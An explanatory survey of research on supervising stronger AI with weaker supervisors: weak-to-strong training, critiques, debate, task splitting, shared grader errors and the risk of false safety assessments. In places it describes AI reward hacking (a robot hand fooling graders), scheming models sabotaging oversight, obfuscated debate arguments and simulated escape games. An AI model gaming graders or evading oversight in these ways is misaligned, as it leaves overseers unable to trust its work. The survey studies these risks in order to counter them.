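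Most of the obvious alternatives didn't help. When about 60% of the labels were right, it helped to keep only those the teacher was most confident about, but this stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Several standard ways of limiting how closely a model fits its training data brought no significant improvement, and neither did training the student to give the same answer to reworded questions. The researchers hadn't tuned these methods carefully, so some may work better than these results suggest.

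### Smaller steps and earlier stopping

In chess, student models did best when the teacher was only slightly weaker, which suggests crossing a large gap in several small steps. A small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels fresh data for one larger still. Alignment researchers call this bootstrapping, and hope each generation of AI can help align the next in the same way. Burns and colleagues placed two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. PGR rose, especially for the larger students, whose accuracy had levelled off without the intermediate models. Preliminary trials found only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, as expected, since a larger gap hadn't lowered PGR in those two families.

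How long the student trains also matters. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. Apparently it learned the task first and the teacher's particular mistakes later. With unlimited data and training, a student that simply fits the teacher's labels should end up imitating the teacher perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero.

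To measure how much this lowers performance, the researchers checked the student against the correct answers during training and kept the best version. On the language tasks, that version's PGR was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than that of the version that best matched the teacher's labels. In reward modelling the gain was about 5 points. They called this "cheating" because a developer who had the correct answers wouldn't need the weak labels. With the confidence loss, using the correct answers to decide when to stop added only about 5 points on the language tasks when the gap between teacher and student was large, so the loss had already prevented much of the student's copying of the teacher late in training.

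*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for two small image-processing networks, a linear teacher and a nonlinear student. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the improvement. When data is scarce, the student fits its training examples too closely, and whether this does harm depends on how many examples there are. A developer of safety research AI would therefore want to stop training at the right time but would have no reliable sign of when that is.

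Reward modelling improved most from extra preparation. Before training the student on the teacher's preferences, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies, without the ratings. This was meant to make the task more prominent in the model's representations before eliciting it. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and reached 30% to 40% with the best possible stopping point. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned a little from them about what good replies look like.

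### Why a student can beat its teacher

The two main theories of these results both attribute the gain to the student's inability to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes, but they differ on why the student can't reproduce them.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measure the difference between two sets of predictions by the average squared difference. Their theorem states that

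student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.30 and the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The theorem concerns squared distances between numbers, so this doesn't mean that the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 20%.

The proof represents every possible set of predictions as a point in space. Pretraining has fixed how the student represents its inputs, and fine-tuning can only choose among simple functions of that representation, so the student can reach only some of the points. The theorem assumes that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two of them is also in the set. It also assumes that the truth is in the set. The teacher is usually outside it. Training moves the student to the reachable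 point closest to the teacher. At that point, the lines to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging gives the bound.

The student therefore improves because it does not reproduce the part of the teacher's error that it cannot represent. If it could reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly, the disagreement between student and teacher would be zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

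A second theorem covers finite training data and students that can only closely approximate the truth, but it adds error terms to the bound, and these matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained eight students, each on a different teacher's labels, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student with the lowest predicted error, calculated as the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher, also had the lowest actual error, so the formula is useful for choosing between teachers. But that student's actual error was 1.07, above the simple bound of 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded the bound.

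In another test, the researchers swapped the roles so that the "teacher" had the better representation. The disagreement between student and teacher then measured how much worse the student had become. A developer who sees a student disagree with its graders can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the student has avoided their mistakes or made its own.

The other account covers yes-or-no questions and similar labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses film reviews as its example. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often. Otherwise it gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by looking for the same two words and learn nothing more, but one that represents the meaning of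 a whole review may do better.

For example, the rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive, but correctly labels a close paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", as negative. If the student gives the same answer to reviews that mean nearly the same thing, it can't fit the wrong label without also getting the paraphrase wrong. When most of the similar reviews have correct labels, the student does better overall by not fitting the wrong one. Similar reviews also help with cases the teacher didn't label. "A complete waste of two hours" contains neither "incredible" nor "horrible", but the student can give it the same answer as similar reviews that have labels.

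The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than half of each class and the student to be reasonably consistent between neighbours. It also needs what Lang and colleagues call expansion, with a strength *c*. If *c* is 0.8, then roughly speaking any large enough set with half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a perfectly consistent student, the bound is

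student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + *a*(1 − 1.5*c*)

where *a* is the teacher's error rate. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with it 20% of the time, and *c* is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, less than the teacher's. Disagreement counts against the student here, although it counts in the student's favour in the bound for numerical predictions. The reason is that this theorem rewards a student for fitting the labels as well as it can, and relies on the neighbours to keep it from fitting the wrong ones.

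Lang and colleagues tested the idea on real film reviews, with paraphrases as neighbours. Among negative reviews with one of the two words, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4% in its worst run. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%, so the student did not improve on the rule. The theory predicted this difference, since the measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On reviews with neither word, for which the student had no labels, it was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones.

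### Where safety research may break the assumptions

The geometric account assumes that a simple function of the student's representation gives the right answer. This is plausible for judging the sentiment of a film review, but less certain for judging whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe to release, because no one has settled what a correct judgement would look like.

Its other requirement may be a bigger problem. The student gains only from mistakes it can't express, and a large model trained on human writing can probably express most human mistakes. For example, a model in 1880 could easily have represented physicists' belief in the aether.

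Safety research may also lack the correctly labelled neighbours that the other account needs. For example, graders who read only the write-up of an experiment miss a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Rewording the write-up produces many neighbours, but they all have the same flaw, and the graders give them all full marks. Even a very consistent student then has no correct label nearby to offset the wrong one. The graders also mislabel every design with this flaw, far more than the half that the theorem allows. The theory gives more reason for hope when graders catch a flaw in some designs but miss it in similar ones, perhaps because they were tired or short of time.

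Theoretical work since 2025 has removed some of the technical conditions. *Quantifying the Gain* covered only numerical predictions, and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends its bound to classification, using a different measure of disagreement. Xu and colleagues drop the requirement that the student's options form a convex set. In their analysis, a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it comes close to the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly the average of the versions of the teacher that training might have produced. Averaging removes mistakes that differ between versions but would keep any that all versions share, so this result seems to offer little protection against a blind spot common to a whole field.

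The student may not even need to be stronger than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a student and teacher that are both simple linear models with the same capacity and training method. Depending on how many examples the teacher labels, the student can keep a larger share of the teacher's useful signal than of the teacher's noise, or the reverse. If the same holds for large models, developers would have to tune the number of weak labels, because collecting more could make the student worse.

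*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes more exactly which mistakes the student copies. It analyses networks in which the teacher's predictions divide into simpler and more complex components. The student copies the components up to the complexity of the true answer and hardly learns the rest. Such a student would therefore ignore a teacher's erratic, complicated mistakes but copy those as simple as the truth, such as always preferring the longer report.

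*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) contains the most troubling result for developers. It constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the teachers' largest mistakes lie in a direction the student can represent. So two equally accurate panels of graders could produce one student that is better than they are and one that is worse. Li and Cai also prove that, in the worst case, a developer with unlimited data but no correct labels does no better than a coin toss at telling whether the student has improved on its teacher. A limited number of correct labels can settle the question, but developers lack them for many safety tasks. The proofs cover students that learn linearly, and large language models may behave differently.

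### How the experiment differs from people supervising stronger AI

Burns and colleagues list several ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem of people supervising superhuman models. The most important is that human mistakes may be very easy for future models to imitate. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model to predict what people think and say, but it didn't specifically teach the GPT-4 models to predict the mistakes of a GPT-2-sized model. Larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though their greater capacity should have made imitation easier. A superhuman model supervised by people might instead reproduce their mistakes by reporting what they would say.

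The researchers tested an extreme case of imitation by writing the teacher's answer into every question, so that the student could copy it perfectly. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In another test, they gave students sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the teacher was a simplified version of the student, which the student could simulate exactly. The encouraging results therefore depend on the kind of mistakes that small language models make, and human graders' mistakes are probably easier for a model to learn.

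Their other main concern is that the strong models had already seen human-level answers to many of these tasks, since simple science questions like those in the tests almost certainly appear in the pretraining data in some form. A future model may have knowledge about alignment that no human has written down, and that may be harder to elicit. To check whether elicitation works without this help, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models pretrained without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 58%), and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 42%). This is good evidence that elicitation can work on a model that hasn't seen labelled answers, though recognising objects in photographs is very different from judging research.

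They also point out that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, which may generalise quite differently. Their own plan assumes that pretrained models won't already be pursuing hidden goals, that a concept like honesty comes naturally to the model, and that moderately superhuman AI will be enough to solve alignment. They present these as assumptions to test.

The plan is to elicit good judgement from a strong model and then use that model as a reward model. This also assumes that its judgement will hold up when another model is trained to produce outputs that it scores highly, which matters especially for training a researcher. Burns and colleagues measured how often their reward models picked the reply that people preferred, but they left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow, so their results don't show how easily another model could game the reward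 models' scores.

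## How weaker AIs can help a human judge

The students in those experiments had to learn what they could from the labels their teachers gave them. A developer can also improve the labels first by having AI help the human grader. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve as the models people judge become more capable.

The helper can be a weaker AI than the model being trained, or a copy of that model. A weaker AI can grade alone, as the small teacher models did in Burns and colleagues' experiments. This saves human effort, but the labels are only as good as the weaker AI. A weaker AI can also advise a human who makes the final decision, so that each may catch mistakes the other misses. A copy of the strong model is a more knowledgeable adviser, since it should recognise any mistake the original could. But it probably also misses the same mistakes,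 and if the model has aims of its own, the copy might help hide its misbehaviour.

Even crude advice can help a human judge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and also better than they did without it. Later methods give the advice more structure, so that the human has to take less on trust.

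### Critiques that point out flaws

A critic reads a piece of work and lists what it thinks is wrong, and the human checks each point before giving a grade. In the honesty experiment whose file name contains the words "scheming test", the critic has to notice one line among hundreds, but the human only has to open the file and look. The human doesn't need to be able to design the experiment or spot the flaw unaided, but the method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

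Criticism works better for showing that an answer is wrong than for showing that it is right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an artificial task in which a model puts a list of words in alphabetical order. A critic can prove the result wrong by naming two neighbouring words in the wrong order. If the critic names none, a judge who wants to be sure the order is right still has to read the whole list.

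In an experiment at OpenAI, people looked for as many flaws as they could find in summaries that answered a question about a long passage. They read only as much of the passage as they needed, and half the time they also saw eight critiques written by a model. The same model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, some with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to detect. Readers found the planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

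Readers might simply accept whatever a critic claims, so the people who had planted the flaws also checked the readers' other criticisms. They judged 71% of the criticisms from readers with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unaided readers. Unaided readers found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7, while readers with critiques found something wrong with 78% and gave them 4.9. Readers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

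Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws partly because they expected this to be the easiest way to measure the effect of help. They had first tried having people compare answers and found that harder to work with, which is a little worrying because preference tuning depends on comparisons. They also found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A human judge gets only what the critic can explain, so some of what the critic detects never affects the labels.

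In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Paid programmers added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they knew at least one problem that a good critique had to mention. OpenAI then used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the programmers agreed less often about which critique was best.

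CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human programmers did. The programmers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers think the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialised knowledge or because the bugs were hard.

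The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who started from its list and deleted or edited entries were more thorough than programmers working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic, but they were no more thorough than the critic. The programmers mainly helped by removing false alarms, which is useful but quite different from supplying the judgement that the AI lacks.

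CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem in an answer, a second human read the critique, and confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the flagged answers. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

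McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved labels, because a full comparison would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and add others, and that consistent new biases could make RLHF worse. For example, a critic might always flag an unusual but sound statistical method as a mistake, and busy graders might usually agree.

In both OpenAI experiments, the critic was about as capable as the model it criticised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) tested much smaller critics. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. No human took part. The idea is that the critic doesn't need to know the answer, since a remark such as "check the boundary case" may be enough to help the strong model use what it already knows.

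Although the critic could solve only 40% of 60 math contest problems by itself, the strong model's score on them rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of just two problems. The strong model's score also rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions.

Much of the last gain may come from having a second attempt. In a further comparison, the researchers gave the strong model, where possible, critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. At least one of sixteen revised answers still followed the instructions in 88.0% of cases, compared with 77.8% for sixteen answers without revision. These bad critiques brought no gain on the science questions, so the content of the critique seems to matter more there.

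### Debate before a judge

A critique can itself be wrong, and a human may not be able to tell. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to address this. Two AIs defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments for several rounds. A less capable judge then picks a winner, which training would reward. The judge only has to decide which side argued better, without having to find the answer. The method works if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

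Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it to a judge who hadn't, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI consultant. The researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time.

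| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, which had no other AI arguing against them, made the judges less accurate. This is probably the best evidence for debate as a source of training labels, because reinforcement learning also pushes a model to convince its grader.

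The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers kept only the verdicts in which a human judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Most of the human judges' mistakes happened because the debater with the right answer argued for it badly, often by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might raise the accuracy further.

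The experiment favoured debate in one important way, because the judges lacked only information and could understand the story once someone quoted it. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. In safety research, debaters could quote code, experimental records and published results, but they may agree about every line of a record and still disagree about whether it shows that a model is safe.

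*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but may be worse at reasoning about it. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science questions. The judges were all language models, and the debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate again gave better results than a single consultant. When only the debaters could read the article, debate also gave better results than unaided judging for all but the weakest judge, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

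Debate did little to improve judges' accuracy when nothing was hidden from them. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with a debate than without one, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate without a debate, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were copies of itself. More rounds of argument didn't help. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and that training them to judge might change the result.

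Another version of the experiment, closer to real training, let the strong model choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly 84% of the time on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, so the judge needs to catch the other 16%. With a single consultant, judges were about as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the strong model's existing mistakes. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

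Neither study trained the debaters to win, although the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished such training. The models had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, which may have made them poor liars. A model trained extensively to win might discover tactics that these models never tried. It might, for example, use what Beth Barnes in 2020 called an obfuscated argument, which is so long and intricate that an honest opponent knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it.

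### Splitting a task into parts

A human can also divide a task that is too hard to judge into questions that are easy enough to answer. To assess an experiment on honesty, for example, the human might ask whether the model has a reason to lie, whether anything reveals to it that this is a test, and whether the code counts the lies correctly. Several copies of a weaker AI each investigate one question, and the human combines their answers into a grade. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) writes the combined judge as Amp(*H*, *W*), for a human *H* amplified by a weaker model *W*.

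A stronger model *S* then learns to imitate the combined judge. In iterated amplification, *S* then replaces *W* as the helper and helps the human judge work that was previously too hard. A related proposal, recursive reward modelling, applies the same idea to the models that score outputs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

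Splitting a judgment into parts assumes that each part is easier to judge than the whole, that the human asks all the questions that matter, and that correct answers to the parts add up to a correct grade. Mathematics often meets these conditions. A proof comes in steps and is valid if every step is, so Lightman and colleagues could ask people to mark solutions one step at a time. An experiment doesn't come with a list of things to check. If the human never thinks to ask about file names, none of the helpers will look at them, and every grade will contain the same mistake. Some critics doubt that safety assessments can be divided this way at all.

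Splitting can also make debate easier to judge. In the original proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge rules only on that. Khan and colleagues dropped this requirement and had judges read the whole transcript. Their results show that debate can help without splitting, but their experiments didn't test whether a ruling on one small point can settle a larger question.

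### Larger gaps between judge and model

A method that helps today's graders may fail when the model is much more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI tries to defeat oversight and another tries to maintain it. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point difference means people prefer the higher-rated model about ten times out of eleven.

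In debates about questions that invite popular misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On a set of simpler reading questions, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. In another game, one AI hid a harmful function in a program and another AI inspected the code. Extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers more often wrote a harmful function that worked, though they didn't hide it any better.

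Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate what happens when developers cross a large gap in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 73% of the time. They estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps, succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify a liar), 10.0% for hidden code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company.

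Debate appears to work much better than the other three, but a judge choosing between two sides would presumably be right about half the time by guessing. The estimates come from simple games between AIs, so they are weak evidence of how often human judges would succeed in a real laboratory. They are still a reason for developers to test whether a form of help benefits the judge or the model being judged more as both improve.

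### Helpers that make the same mistakes

A second opinion is worth little if it comes from someone who is wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this affects AI graders. They started from an existing formula that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, *c*, with how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent, *e*:

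similarity = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a model and its grader each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *e* is 0.82. The grader then shares only a tenth of the model's mistakes and can catch the rest. Now suppose *c* is 0.91. The similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and the two are both wrong on 5.5% of questions. The grader is equally accurate but now shares more than half of the model's mistakes, and it will probably mark those as correct.

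Goel and colleagues refined the formula to account for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer. They then had nine language models grade 39 other models' answers to several thousand exam questions without an answer key. Each grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. More accurate models also tend to resemble good graders, so they corrected for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every grader.

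In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers had the right answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Choosing a grader from another company doesn't necessarily remove this bias, because graders also favored similar models from different families. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, so independent graders may become harder to find.

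The same concern applies to training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, and the strong students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their weak teachers. A weaker model can still teach a stronger one if it has learned things the stronger one hasn't.

These results count against using a copy of the strong model as the only helper, though Saunders and colleagues showed that a model can find flaws in its own summaries. A copy probably helps much more with slips than with false beliefs. A model that forgot about a revealing file name while designing an experiment may notice it when asked to look for leaks. But if the model believes that such names don't matter, its copy will too. A weaker AI with different training, or a human, has a better chance of objecting.

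### Better labels and better use of labels

Helping the grader makes the labels more accurate, while weak-to-strong methods try to make better use of existing labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the two as one research direction, combine them freely, and compare any new method with the best methods of both kinds. Jan Leike has also argued for combining them.

Suppose that human graders are right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from weaker AIs, and that a student trained on perfect labels would be right 90% of the time. If weak-to-strong training closes half of the gap between the graders' accuracy and 90%, the student reaches 75% when the graders work alone and 82.5% when they have help. But the mistakes that remain after help may be the ones that graders and helpers share, and the student may be especially likely to copy those. If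 it copied all of them, it would reach only 75%, the same as without help. A developer therefore needs to know which errors the help removes as well as how many.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues sketch two combined methods. In one, a human asks the model to criticise two answers, chooses between them, and records how confident they are in the choice. The developer then trains the reward model either on only the confident choices, or on all of them with an added term much like the confidence loss. The accuracy of Khan and colleagues' most confident judges gives the idea some support. But in Burns and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection helped only when the labels were quite poor, so it may add little for graders who already have good help.

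The other method trains *S* on grades from Amp(*H*, *W*) with random errors added. The errors make the labels worse, but they are meant to make the combined judge harder to imitate exactly, so that *S* learns what makes an experiment good rather than what this particular human and these helpers would say about it.

The two lines of research have stayed separate partly for practical reasons. Critiques and debates need a helper that can at least follow instructions, while the most informative weak-to-strong experiments use a teacher far weaker than the student. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2023, a model as weak as GPT-2 couldn't take part in a debate, and the models that could were too close in ability to the best ones to leave a large gap between teacher and student.

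The two approaches also differ if the strong model is scheming, meaning that it hides its own aims and behaves well only when it expects people to notice. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a test in which one team trains a model to sabotage an oversight method and another team tries to get good results from it anyway. They admit it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on such a model. A commenter on their post thought that some forms of scalable oversight would do well on this test, but expected that no weak-to-strong method would. A strong model that is trying to deceive its weak supervisor has no reason to generalise as the supervisor hoped, but a good critic might still catch the deception.

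Researchers have begun to test combinations. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, concludes that debate aids weak-to-strong training. Jin and colleagues used weak critics to train strong models. The strong model used a critique to revise an answer, and they kept the critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the model, without showing it the critique, to give each next word the probability it would have given after reading the critique. They wanted the model to absorb the advice so that it would no longer need the critic.

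On the test of following instructions, the average score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers suggest that weak critiques are a noisier guide for scientific reasoning, which requires every step to be right. The method also used an answer key to decide which critiques to keep, so the supervision was stronger than the term "weak critic" implies. For a task such as designing honesty tests, a developer would have to replace the key with the judgment of a human who has help, and any mistake shared by the human and the helpers would end up in the training data.

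## The view that neither kind of supervision is enough, and the tests proposed in reply

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued in detail that neither strong nor weak supervision is enough. Mistakes that graders and their AI helpers share are also central to this argument. The group thinks that even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, the AIs' work could convince everyone involved that a dangerous model is safe to release. Geoffrey Irving, a member of the group, is also an inventor of debate, so these doubts about scalable oversight come partly from someone who has worked on it for years.

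### From flawed grades to a false assurance of safety

The argument starts from the plan to have each AI model work with human colleagues on how to align its successor. Their research produces what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps align the model after it.

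The plan fails if the first AI in the chain sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the successor, but then the researchers at least know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a failure that nobody notices, in which the assessment looks convincing but is wrong.

They think this could happen because the assessment depends on tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test on a weaker model implies for a stronger one. Unlike physicists with the aether, researchers can't count on later results to expose a mistake in time. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers might be unable to tell, at any given moment, whether most alignment research is right or most of it is wrong.

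Human approval is a poor guide on such tasks, because training on it rewards whatever passes review. In OpenAI's early work on RLHF, people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. An AI trained on approval to do safety research could similarly learn to produce arguments that only appear sound.

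Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, of which ten contain an obvious flaw and ten others a subtle one. Reviewers catch nine of the obvious flaws and one of the subtle ones, so ten flawed reports get through. The developer then trains the AI on the reviewers' grades until the obvious flaws disappear. Reviewers now catch one flawed report per 100, down from ten, so the AI seems far more reliable. But nine flawed reports still get through, almost as many as before. If a subtle flaw also makes results look cleaner, training can make it more common, and then more flawed reports get through.

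### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Human scientists also want their colleagues' approval, but training shapes an AI's work towards approval much more directly. An AI can also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, like the file name that reveals a test for scheming, and reviewers don't know to look for them. Some clues may be much harder to notice than a file name, because language models can pick up who wrote a text from small details and so might recognise a test by its style alone.

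AIs also produce research much faster than people do, which leaves reviewers with more errors to find and less time for each paper. Some arguments may eventually be too hard for any human to review, if the method for aligning a superintelligence relies on concepts that people don't have. If an AI invents its own measure of success, a hidden flaw in that measure can affect every later project that uses it. So far, people have defined most of these measures, including the PGR that AIs tried to raise in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

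Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch, and a strange mistake may be easy to fix once someone notices it. AI reviewers could help with the volume, though not with mistakes they share with the AI that did the work. The point about approval seems the hardest to answer, because it follows from how training works and doesn't depend on AIs making strange mistakes.

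### Why a gradable substitute and a divided task may both fall short

A developer who can't rely on direct human feedback can still train a model on a substitute task that can be graded, such as forecasting the results of existing honesty tests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that checking whether the skill carries over to designing new tests would require someone to judge the model's designs, which is the task the substitute was meant to avoid.

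They aren't persuaded by Amodei's expectation that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will generalise to tasks that can't be checked. Models write well even though writing has no answer key, but they could have learned this from ordinary feedback, because people can tell good writing from bad. This objection seems right, although it only removes one piece of evidence for generalisation and doesn't show that generalisation will fail.

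Researchers could avoid the problem by understanding generalisation well enough to predict when a substitute will work. Otherwise they need a better way to judge the real task, which scalable oversight is meant to provide. The case for strong supervision therefore partly depends on progress with weak supervision. Even with a good oversight method, a developer might train on the substitute because it was cheaper and use the oversight method only to check the result.

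Scalable oversight also falls short, because splitting up a task doesn't remove the need for judgement. For example, the evidence for a new model's safety might include an experiment on a "model organism", a model that researchers trained to misbehave so that they could study it. A program can check the code and a critic can check the statistics, but someone still has to decide how far the results apply to the new model, and experts may disagree. If the results are given too much weight, the whole assessment may be wrong.

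Splitting is still useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear how often this is true in alignment research. They expect less from attempts to improve human judgement alone, such as better review software or the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of what the others said, and revise.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

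The overall conclusion can also be wrong even if the answer to every part is correct. In debate as first proposed, the parts form a deductive argument, so the conclusion is right if every step is. A safety assessment instead combines probability estimates, and how to combine them depends on whether the estimates could all be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. For illustration, suppose a company starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend so heavily on one assumption about how models behave that the last nine add nothing to the first. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the risk is 33%. A company that treated the papers as independent would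 underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if each paper was correct on its own.

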